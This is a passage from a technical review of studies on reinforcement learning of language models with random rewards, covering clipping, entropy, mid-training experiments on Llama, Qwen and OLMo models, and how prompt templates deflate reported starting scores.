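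This comparison of sizes isn't decisive, because it leaves out direction. With random rewards, the raw term pushes the model in a random direction at each update, while the correction may keep pushing it in the same direction. The combined effect of random pushes grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while that of consistent pushes grows in proportion to the number. A consistent push one-seventeenth as strong would therefore catch up after about 17², or 289, updates, and Shao and colleagues' main run had about 2,400. This estimate is generous to the correction, since it assumes that all the clipped tokens push the same way, and the true ratio could be well above 17. A small bias could therefore matter over a long run, but this calculation doesn't establish whether it does.

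The training runs in *Exploration vs Exploitation* are stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on MATH-500 without clipping, and some of the runs with clipping got worse. The team also tried tighter limits, with $\epsilon$ at 0.15 and 0.1, and ran each setting six times. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones reached about 70% regardless of the limit. If clipping caused the gains, tighter clipping should probably have produced larger or more frequent ones.

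The gain Wu and colleagues got from training Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards also fits poorly with an explanation based on the upper clipping limit, because they used DAPO, which raises that limit. But DAPO still clips, so this is only weak evidence against the clipping explanation.

### What clipping does to entropy

The Columbia team agrees that clipping makes a model concentrate on its existing preferences. They measured this through entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates on a few:

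$$H=-\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

With two equally likely responses, the entropy is 0.69. If one response has a probability of 90%, it falls to 0.33.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The researchers explain the rise with a result about a single unclipped update. With two possible responses, random rewards lower the expected entropy if the likelier response has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher. So a model that already strongly prefers one response tends to become less sure of it. To check whether this applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training problems. On 358 of the problems, the model's preferences were lopsided enough for entropy to rise.

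Clipping limits how much an unlikely response can gain from a lucky reward, which counteracts this spreading. The team regards clipping as a form of regularization, which keeps the model from changing too much at once.

Clipping lowers entropy by concentrating probability on the responses the model already favors, but this alone does not explain the higher score, which also rose in unclipped runs where entropy increased. On past AIME problems, which are harder than most of DeepScaleR, entropy fell with clipping but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. The team concludes that entropy has no direct causal relationship with performance. Whether concentrating on a few responses raises or lowers accuracy depends on whether those responses are mostly right.

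### Which models should benefit

*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a different explanation, in which the model's strength on the training problems decides the outcome. It starts from the signal that a correct reward would have provided. Suppose *n* of the *G* rollouts for a prompt are correct. A correct reward gives each of them a 1, and the group's mean is *n*/*G*, so each correct rollout is 1 − *n*/*G* above the mean. Together they receive *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. (The team leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

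With coin tosses, the correct rollouts together receive zero on average. The team calls the shortfall "damage", and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, this gives 4 × 12/16 = 3 when four rollouts are correct, 8 × 8/16 = 4 when eight are, and 12 × 4/16 = 3 when 12 are. The formula is symmetric, so the expected damage is the same for a model that gets a quarter of its answers right as for one that gets three-quarters right. It therefore does not predict that strong models will benefit more than weak ones.

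The team's prediction that they do depends on a further argument about two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward, and a false negative is a right answer that doesn't. The table gives the expected number of each in a group of 16. The last column, calculated from the same formulas, gives the share of the expected damage from groups with more false positives than false negatives.

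| Correct rollouts | Expected damage | False positives | False negatives | Share from groups with more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 96% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1% |

For a strong model, nearly all the damage comes from groups where the main mistake is failing to reward right answers. The team considers this less harmful than rewarding wrong answers, so it expects strong models to be more likely to improve.

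In the team's formula, false positives and false negatives each account for half of the expected damage, however strong the model is. When *n* of *G* rollouts are correct, each false positive does *n*/*G* damage and each false negative does (*G* − *n*)/*G*. With 12 correct rollouts out of 16, two false positives at 0.75 add up to 1.5, as do six false negatives at 0.25.

A more basic problem is that damage measures only how far random rewards fall short of correct ones. Correct answers receive no net push at any value of *n*, so the formula can't explain why accuracy would rise. It does help explain why some runs are steadier than others. The variance of the damage is *n*(*G* − *n*)/4*G*, which is largest when half the rollouts are correct. The team observed that accuracy fluctuated much more in models that started near 50% than in those that started near 70%.

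### Llama and QwQ models that improved

The experiments are more convincing than the formula. The team tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from its much stronger R1 model. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients became extremely large and performance collapsed. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and didn't collapse, which suggests that clipping mainly kept training stable here. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with clipping, didn't make similar gains.

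When trained on the past AIME problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, both improved steadily in the early stages, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. This fits the idea that a model benefits from random rewards only on problems it can already solve fairly often.

The team takes these results as evidence that the effect isn't specific to Qwen. QwQ-32B is weak evidence because it is also a Qwen model, although the paper counts it as a separate family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is more informative, since the ordinary Llama models didn't benefit from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' tests. It differs from them in its extra training on another model's reasoning. Its result therefore counts against attributing the effect to the Qwen family itself, but supports the broader idea that earlier training determines what random rewards can bring out.

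This doesn't rule out memorized answers, however. The paper states in one place that the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, and in an appendix it describes the Llama family as uncontaminated. The model may also have gained by writing shorter responses. It tends to reason at length, and the team limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so a response could have failed only because it reached the limit.

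### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Clay and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts as well as the model. On a narrow set of prompts, they expect the rewards to sharpen whatever the model already tends to do. On a broad set, the rewards encourage arbitrary responses to all kinds of requests, and the model gradually loses what it has learned.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 problems from DeepScaleR was enough to reproduce the gains, while training it on 10,000 chatbot prompts barely improved its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. Entropy stayed low throughout training on the DeepScaleR problems, but with the chatbot prompts it jumped at the first step and remained high.

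Clay and colleagues got a different result with OLMo 3. They trained the instruction-tuned version on 100 mathematics prompts, and by step 400 its accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 86% to about 32%. It lost only about three points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and two on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Its entropy fell slightly, meaning that it had become a little more certain of its responses.

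They then trained the same version on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's own reinforcement-learning data, which mix several subjects. Entropy rose sharply around step 400, and scores on all three tests collapsed. Entropy began to rise earlier in the base model, and later in a version that had been further trained on preferred and rejected responses. More post-training seems to make a model more resistant to this kind of damage, at least for a while.

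These experiments show that the prompts matter, but not which of their properties is responsible. The narrow sets were smaller, more repetitive and entirely mathematical. Clay and colleagues think repetition matters most, because it drives a model towards its prior. But Shao and colleagues got large gains with far less repetition when they trained on the full DeepScaleR collection, which has tens of thousands of problems, so the subject of the prompts may matter more.

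The OLMo 3 result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that random rewards sharpen a model's existing tendencies. A model that solves 86% of GSM8K problems should improve if training only makes it more consistent. Clay and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on initial accuracy, and OLMo 3 may have been much less accurate on the 100 training prompts than on GSM8K. If so, training could have strengthened tendencies that lead to wrong answers, and these could have carried over to the easier GSM8K problems. We can't tell whether this happened without knowing the model's initial accuracy on the training prompts.

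### Where the accounts agree and the experiments conflict

In all these accounts, the reward changes the model and the model's prior largely determines whether the change helps, so the same random rewards can improve one model and damage another. None of the accounts requires the model to learn new mathematics.

When Shao and colleagues replaced the official prompt with meaningless Latin placeholder text, the MATH-500 score of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect, but given such a large gain, the model may well be in a state where many disturbances raise its score. If so, a random walk could raise it with or without clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes Oertell and colleagues as blaming both the algorithm and evaluation artifacts. A low starting score caused by an unsuitable prompt would be one such artifact.

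The direct conflict is over what happens when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trains on random rewards with and without clipping:

| Experiment | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Consistent gains | No gain on average; some runs reach high accuracy |
| Oertell and colleagues | GRPO gains on one seed and loses on another | RLOO and REBEL stay roughly flat |
| *Exploration vs Exploitation* | Some runs gain, others fail or get worse | Runs often gain |

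Some of the disagreement may come from the settings. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Oertell and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens and used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate, half their batch size, and different training problems. Such settings could make gains slower or less regular. But they can't explain the conflict between the other two groups, whose settings were nearly identical. The Columbia team says the prompts differed because Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to box the answer, but Shao and colleagues describe using the official Qwen prompt, which includes it.

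Chance could account for much of the rest. The results vary so much between seeds that a few runs give a poor estimate of the average. If each run were equally likely to improve or get worse, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least four out of six would improve.

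## Experiments that change mid-training and then apply reinforcement learning

Model families differ in much more than their mid-training, so a better way to test the effect of mid-training is to vary it in one model and then apply the same reinforcement learning to every version. Several groups have done this, mostly with small Llama models, and another group followed OLMo 2 through its own mid-training. Only the OLMo 2 experiments include random rewards. The others reward correct answers, so they help explain why Llama gains less than Qwen in general, but they are only indirect evidence about the coin-toss puzzle.

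### Training Llama on more mathematics

Wang and colleagues first applied the same GRPO training to the 3B base models of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Qwen's responses gradually became longer and its scores rose. Llama's responses grew until they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, typically opening with a box for the final answer and then repeating themselves. Llama's scores rose only slightly, except on GSM8K, where its score fell. Writing the answer first is a serious handicap because the model can't reason before answering. The repetition probably persisted because a reward based on the answer doesn't penalize the text that follows it.

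They then trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of different mixtures and repeated the reinforcement learning:

| Mid-training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Web pages from FineMath-4plus | Slight gain, with long and repetitive responses |
| Web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro | Large gain |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% short worked solutions | No better than the web pages alone |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% short solutions, 1% instruction data | Better than without instruction data after 200 steps |
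| MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% long worked solutions | Large further gain, then sudden drops |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% long solutions, 1% instruction data | Better after 150 steps, but still collapses |

The two web collections make the most useful comparison. Both runs started from the same model and used the same number of tokens, so neither extra training nor extra mathematics is enough to explain the large gain. One possible reason is repetition, since FineMath-4plus has only 9.6 billion tokens and Llama went through it about twice. Another is that a language model had cleaned up the MegaMath pages. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rewrite the text for a larger collection of the same kind, which worked about as well. Synthetic data from a Llama model therefore helped another Llama model, without any text from Qwen at this stage.

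The collapse after training on long solutions depended partly on the reinforcement-learning settings. A more detailed prompt, which described an assistant that thinks before it answers, made response length grow more smoothly. Scores still fell late in training until the team also raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192. With both changes, the model improved steadily for 400 steps. Researchers who use one fixed setup to compare model families could easily mistake a problem like this for a lack of ability.

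In a longer run, they mid-trained Llama on 100 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to the versions at 20, 70 and 100 billion. The 70- and 100-billion versions scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion version was better afterwards. The additional mid-training had changed something that the usual base-model tests didn't measure.

The full recipe had two stages. In the first, Llama trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, with 72.5% of the mix coming from the larger MegaMath collection and most of the rest from general web pages, code and short solutions. In the second, the team lowered the learning rate over another 20 billion tokens and made three versions, one with long worked solutions, one with short ones and one with a mixture of both. Each version also had 10% instruction data. The table gives the 3B model's accuracy before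 reinforcement learning.

| Test | Original Llama | After 200B tokens | Long | Mixed | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| MATH-500 | 7.4% | 22.4% | 25.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the version with long solutions, which had scored lowest of the three on these tests, matched Qwen2.5 3B. The other two ended slightly behind, especially on harder problems. Wang and colleagues present this comparison as training curves, and only at the 3B size. At 1B, the version with long solutions did slightly worse than the others.

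This is good evidence that mid-training can remove most of Llama's disadvantage, at least at this size, but it is less clear what Llama gained. In shorter trials, solutions derived from GSM8K, MATH and similar collections helped more than solutions from miscellaneous web pages, so the team used the first kind in the final stage. They describe this as matching the training data to the tasks. It also means that Llama was trained on problems resembling the tests, and may have acquired some of the same narrow advantages that make Qwen's results hard to interpret.

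### The habit of checking and backtracking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether Llama lacks the habits of checking and backtracking that long worked solutions often demonstrate. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle takes little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

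The 3B base models of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 both started with low scores on the puzzles. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of them and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify four behaviors in the responses: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before PPO, and it checked results and backtracked more as its score rose. Backtracking was also uncommon in Llama 3.1 70B, so larger models don't necessarily backtrack often.

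They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. To check whether practice on the puzzle or longer responses explained the gain, they trained two other versions, one on Countdown problems with empty reasoning and one on placeholder tokens of the same length as the real reasoning. Both finished at 30–35%, about the same as the original Llama. Surprisingly, Llama did just as well when it had trained only on solutions with wrong answers, as long as they demonstrated the habits.

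A further experiment is closer to mid-training than fine-tuning on a single puzzle is. The team continued Llama's pretraining on text from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, filtered to emphasize the four habits. Llama then improved on Countdown about as much as Qwen. So a model can acquire the missing habits from more general mathematical text, although the researchers measured the benefit on the same puzzle. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) similarly criticizes work that adds generated "cognitive behavioral" traces during mid-training as limited to small datasets and narrow tasks.

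### Several solutions to the same problem

Training on wrong solutions doesn't always work as well as training on correct ones. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write up to 64 solutions to each of about 7,100 GSM8K questions. Their prompts suggested methods from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backward or dividing a problem into parts. They kept only correct solutions, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied GRPO. They call the fine-tuning mid-training, but it is far smaller than the training Wang and colleagues gave Llama, and it starts from an instruction-tuned model.

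The table gives average pass@64 on six mathematics tests.

| Fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| 16 solutions per question | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 solutions per question | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. Fine-tuning the model on varied solutions beforehand mostly prevented this loss. The benefit was smaller on MATH-500 with two attempts, where the model scored 56.5% after reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning and 59.7% with fine-tuning on 32 solutions per question.

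Variety in the solutions to each question seems to matter more than the number of questions. With 7,408 training examples in each case, results after reinforcement learning were about 7% better in relative terms with 16 solutions to each of 463 questions than with one solution to each of 7,408 questions.

RRV and colleagues explain this by looking at how much one update changes the probability of a sampled token. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $A$ the advantage. If the model already gives the token a probability of $1-\epsilon$, and if it instead divides its probability evenly among $N$ options, the changes are approximately

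$$\Delta\pi\approx\eta A\,\epsilon^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta\pi\approx\eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

(Here $\epsilon$ is the probability left over for other tokens, not the clipping limit.) When one token has a probability of 95%, the change is 0.0025$\eta A$. With four equally likely options, it is about 0.19$\eta A$, 75 times as large. Reinforcement learning can therefore shift a model among several continuations it has learned, but it changes very little in a model that has learned only one. The calculation covers a single token and assumes an even split, so it explains the general idea better than it predicts scores.

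When the team fine-tuned the model on solutions with wrong final answers, it did worse after reinforcement learning than it did without the fine-tuning, on all six tests. This seems to contradict the Countdown result, but the difference may lie in the solutions. A failed Countdown attempt can still demonstrate searching and checking well, and Claude is a much stronger model than Llama 3.2 3B. A small model's wrong answer to a grade-school problem more likely reflects a mistake in the reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues also tested on the puzzle they had trained on, while the model trained on GSM8K solutions was tested on much harder mathematics.

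The model in this experiment generated its own data, and a separate reward model scored the candidate solutions. Other methods with similar names rely more on outside models. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "thinking mid-training" stage in which a stronger model adds reasoning to pretraining text. The model being trained then goes through both supervised and reinforcement learning, with a judge scoring its thoughts. If a model gained more from reinforcement learning after such a stage, the improvement could come from the stronger model's text, the earlier rewards, or both.

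### Small models with fully known training data

All these experiments start from Llama models whose pretraining data Meta hasn't published. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. Their program chose the operations, then turned them into a story, for example about a zoo or a school. They kept the data for each training stage separate and counted a response as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

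One experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a second story setting. Those examples were very simple, with two operations each. The reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. If the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to apply its skills there. If it made up 1%, reinforcement learning worked even on problems with 20 operations. A small difference in earlier data can thus determine whether the same reinforcement learning succeeds, although the threshold could be quite different for a model of practical size. The models had a Qwen2.5-style architecture, which evidently isn't enough to make up for missing data.

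They also found that reinforcement learning could do more than elicit existing skills. The model in this experiment had seen problems with up to ten operations in pretraining. On such problems, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, which is consistent with elicitation. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on these and on problems with 15 to 20. The model had learned to combine familiar operations into longer solutions, which it had previously done rarely or never. Training on problems that were much too easy or too hard was less useful.

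Zhang and colleagues then added a mid-training stage with the same objective as pretraining but concentrated on problems at the edge of the model's ability. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Because the team controlled all the data, this is stronger causal evidence than the Llama experiments, but it comes from a model that only solves generated arithmetic problems.

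### Following OLMo 2 through its training

Mao and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to 25 versions of OLMo 2 7B from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. Each run had 500 updates, each using four responses to one problem. They trained a small set of added weights instead of changing all of the model's weights. Every version had four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

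| Point in training | Starting accuracy | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34B tokens into pretraining | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5B tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |
| 50B tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 |

Reinforcement learning with correct rewards was already very effective for OLMo 2 on this task before mid-training, but the model's response to random rewards changed soon after mid-training began.

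Of the eight runs behind the average gain of 26.8 points, four finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. The average random-reward gain also varied across the 12 mid-training versions, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three of them, after 5, 21 and 42 billion tokens. The average over all 12 is about 3.7 points, slightly less than the gain at the end of pretraining.

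Mid-training made large gains from random rewards possible but far from reliable, and this is clearer in individual runs than in the averages. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining versions finished at 50% or higher, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training versions did. Another 20 of the 96 reached 50% at some point but finished below it. A model that starts at 20% can get much worse, while one that starts at 2.5% can barely fall, and this lowers the averages for later versions.

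The same pattern didn't hold for every task, so the point at which a model can benefit from reinforcement learning evidently depends on the skill. On questions about invented people and cities, where the prompt contained all the facts, correct rewards raised accuracy to about 97% after only 462 billion tokens of pretraining. On Python programming problems, correct rewards had little effect in nearly every pretraining version the team tested, but they brought all 16 mid-training runs to at least 16.5%. Runs with random rewards occasionally reached 19%.

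### What reachability means

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far, and how readily, a model can improve from its current state under fixed conditions. Formally, it is

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\ \mathbb E_U\big[S(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathfrak A$ is the set of allowed training procedures, and $\mathcal A_B$ is one such procedure with a training budget of $B$. $U$ stands for the randomness in training, and $S$ is the score on the task. (They write $J$ for the score.) The supremum, sup, means the best value that any allowed procedure can reach or approach. Reachability is therefore the highest average score attainable within the budget, not the score of the luckiest run.

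Two versions of OLMo 2 with the same score before reinforcement learning gained very different amounts from it. The versions, taken after 462 and 839 billion tokens of pretraining, both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from the earlier version reached 8.5%, and the best run from the later one reached 55.0%.

Random-reward training never uses the correct answers, so its average gain gives a lower limit on how much a model can improve without them. The limit is uninformative when random rewards make a model worse, because another procedure that doesn't use the answers might still have helped. Picking the best run afterwards doesn't qualify, since it requires knowing the answers. Choosing one run out of eight uses at most three bits of information, but it can greatly change the reported score when some runs reach 77% and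 others 3%.

They call a model "dormant" if neither reward helps, "receptive" if only correct rewards do, and "autodidactic" if random rewards also help. These labels are useful for describing the versions in the table, but the 12 mid-training versions develop in a less orderly way than the labels suggest.

### Identical responses and rewards

A mid-trained model might gain more only because it produces better responses to learn from. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored responses, with the same coin tosses. Both models learned from responses by the mid-trained version and from responses by the version at the end of pretraining. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs, followed by the highest final accuracy.

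| Source of responses | Trained model: end of pretraining | Trained model: 5B tokens into mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | +0.6 (9.5%) | +4.5 (80.0%) |
| 5B tokens into mid-training | +2.9 (14.0%) | +13.7 (57.0%) |

The mid-trained version gained more from either set. Response quality and chance in the rewards were the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference. The experiment also used no clipping, so clipping can't have caused the large gains.

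The evidence is less certain than the averages suggest, because only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that test, the mid-trained version changed more when both models learned from the earlier version's responses. The test counted changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that the mid-trained version improved more.

A bigger problem is that the scoring program could take the number from the wrong answer, because the version from the end of pretraining often answered the question and then invented and answered another. When the program ignored everything from the next question onward, the earlier version started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the mid-trained version started at only 14.5%. Some of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards therefore probably came from learning to stop after the first answer. Under this revised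 scoring, the earlier version fell to an average of 21–29% with random rewards, while the mid-trained version rose to 38–39%, close to the earlier version's starting score.

Random rewards may thus have partly removed a handicap that appeared early in mid-training. The mid-trained model may have been filling in the requested answer line before working out the answer. About 94% of its responses contained an answer marker at first, but only about half did after training. In the main experiment, 11 of the 15 random-reward runs that finished at 50% or higher scored zero when the answer had to be on the line the prompt asked for. The model was giving more correct answers but following the instructions less often, so learning the required format can't explain these gains.

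### Questions made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also tested what the prompt contributes. Using OLMo 2 after 50 billion tokens of mid-training, they replaced every training question with random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning in one condition, and made the entire prompt random in the other. They used random rewards in both conditions and tested the models on real arithmetic problems.

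With the instruction, the 32 runs ended between 0% and 68.5%. Half changed by more than ten points, four of them upward, and eight fell to 5% or below. The average dropped from 20.5% to 17.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation. The fully random prompts also excluded digits and words such as "solve", so the instruction wasn't the only difference.

Training on real arithmetic questions did no better. With random rewards, 32 runs produced three gains of more than ten points and 15 falls to 5% or below. The gains in this experiment don't seem to depend on practising actual mathematics. An instruction that gets the model to write mathematical text may be enough, since random updates can then improve or worsen how it writes that text.

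The team repeated the test with two other base models, using eight runs for each condition. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B, which started at about 44%, gained more than ten points in four runs and reached 91.5% in one. Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 25.5%, gained more than ten points in only one run and fell to 5% or below in three. Neither model gained more than ten points without the instruction. The two families therefore differ even when the training prompts contain no problems, but eight runs are too few to measure the difference precisely.

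### Why OLMo improved in one study and not in others

Comparing the experiments resolves much of the apparent conflict between these gains and the results that Shao and colleagues found for OLMo 2 and Clay and colleagues found for OLMo 3.

| Study | Model | Test | Starting accuracy | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Finished OLMo 2 7B | MATH-500 | 9.0% | Little change |
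| Mao and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, 5B tokens into mid-training | Generated arithmetic | 13.5% | +26.8 on average |
| Mao and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, 50B tokens into mid-training | Generated arithmetic | 20.5% | −6.7 on average |
| Clay and colleagues | OLMo 3 after instruction tuning | GSM8K | 86% | Fell to about 32% |
| Mao and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B, 100B tokens into mid-training | Generated arithmetic | 30.0% | +17.7 on average |

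One obvious difference is the task. The generated problems closely resemble the grade-school arithmetic that OLMo 2's developers emphasized in mid-training, while MATH-500 consists of harder competition problems. If random rewards can only bring out what a model has already learned, they should help OLMo 2 more on the generated problems than on MATH-500.

The choice of checkpoint may matter even more. Shao and colleagues used the finished OLMo 2, which averages the weights from three mid-training runs. The closest checkpoint in the new experiments comes from the end of one of those runs, at 50 billion tokens, and random rewards made it worse on average. The two studies therefore agree that random rewards don't reliably help once mid-training is complete. The 26.8-point gain came from an intermediate checkpoint that few researchers would otherwise train with reinforcement learning.

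The number of runs and the way researchers select them can also make the results look more different than they are. With real arithmetic questions, three of 32 runs from the 50-billion-token version gained more than ten points. If that rate is typical, a single run has about a 91% chance of showing no such gain. Mao and colleagues plot the best run for each version in their main figures, although they also report all the others. They chose their settings after an earlier search of 1,224 runs, of which about 11% produced a gain.

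Those settings may have affected the results. In a smaller comparison, five of 15 random-reward runs with groups of four responses gained more than ten points, and none of 15 runs with groups of eight did. Shao and colleagues used groups of 16. But the larger search found almost no difference between groups of four and eight, so group size is at best a tentative explanation.

The two OLMo 3 studies differ mainly in post-training. Mao and colleagues used the model from the end of mid-training, and four of their eight random-reward runs gained more than ten points. That model started at 30% under a scoring method that could miss correct answers. Clay and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version, which had little room to improve and could lose a lot from random changes.

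## Inflated claims about reasoning and generalization

OLMo 2's starting accuracy in Mao and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on how they scored its responses. A low starting score makes any later gain look larger, which matters when researchers then claim that a model has learned to reason.

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that the model learned a new skill, that it uses an old one more often, or that the researchers measured its starting score too low. The last possibility is the easiest to check. Let $s_0$ be the reported starting score, $s_1$ the score after training, and $s_0^{*}$ the score the untrained model gets with a more suitable prompt. Then

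$$s_1-s_0=(s_0^{*}-s_0)+(s_1-s_0^{*})$$

Changing the prompt alone could have produced part of the gain. The rest can come from elicitation, new learning or both. This split may slightly understate the effect of training, because the trained model might also do better with another prompt.

### How a template lowers the starting score

A chat template is fixed text that a program wraps around a question to mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. *Reasoning or Memorization?* compared accuracy on MATH-500 with and without the official template, averaged over 16 responses per problem:

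| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B base | 67.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B base | 69.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-14B base | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.6% | 38.2% |

The template lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by almost 20 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards raises it. The scores of the instruction-tuned models, which were trained with their templates, hardly change. Qwen3 has the same problem, though it is much smaller in the 8B and 14B models. An experiment that uses the template with the 4B base model starts almost 30 points below the score the model can reach.

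The Fudan group concludes that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain comes from adapting to the template, since training mostly restores the score the model had without the template. The group also takes this as a sign of memory recall, but that doesn't follow, because the model could return to that score by either solving the problems or remembering them.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest why the Qwen models do so well when given a question without a prompt template. Alibaba used question-answer pairs in pretraining, and if it joined each question to its answer as plain text, the base model would already have learned to answer questions without a template. In their test on 500 MATH questions, the Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer when given only the question, while Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template than without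 one.

The wrong prompt template can completely hide a model's math ability. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, it scored 0.0% on MATH-500. It scored 50.6% with Qwen's template, 61.6% with four worked examples, and 69.0% with the question alone.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from each of three starting points. With a suitable set of training questions, all three reached an average of about 40% on five mathematics tests:

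| Prompt | Average before training | Approximate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 32 |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 16 |
| Bare question | 33.1% | 7 |

A paper could therefore report a gain of either 7 or 32 points for practically the same final result. In the runs with a template, part of the gain came from reinforcement learning repairing damage that the template had caused.

Shao and colleagues report that the meaningless Latin text that did 19.4 points better than Qwen's official prompt also beat two prompts from other published work. If we take the score with this text as $s_0^{*}$, the 21.4-point gain from random rewards splits into 19.4 points that a prompt alone can produce and 2.0 from training. For correct rewards, the split is 19.4 and 9.7. Choosing the best of several prompts by their test scores slightly inflates the untrained model's score, but that can hardly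 account for 19 points on 500 problems.

### Re-measuring published results

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with official figures and standardized measurements. The papers included three that rewarded a model's own confidence, the study that trained on one example, and *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported starting scores that were much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does in a proper evaluation.

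If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 is 64.3% instead of 49.4%, and the trained models' scores stay the same, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2.

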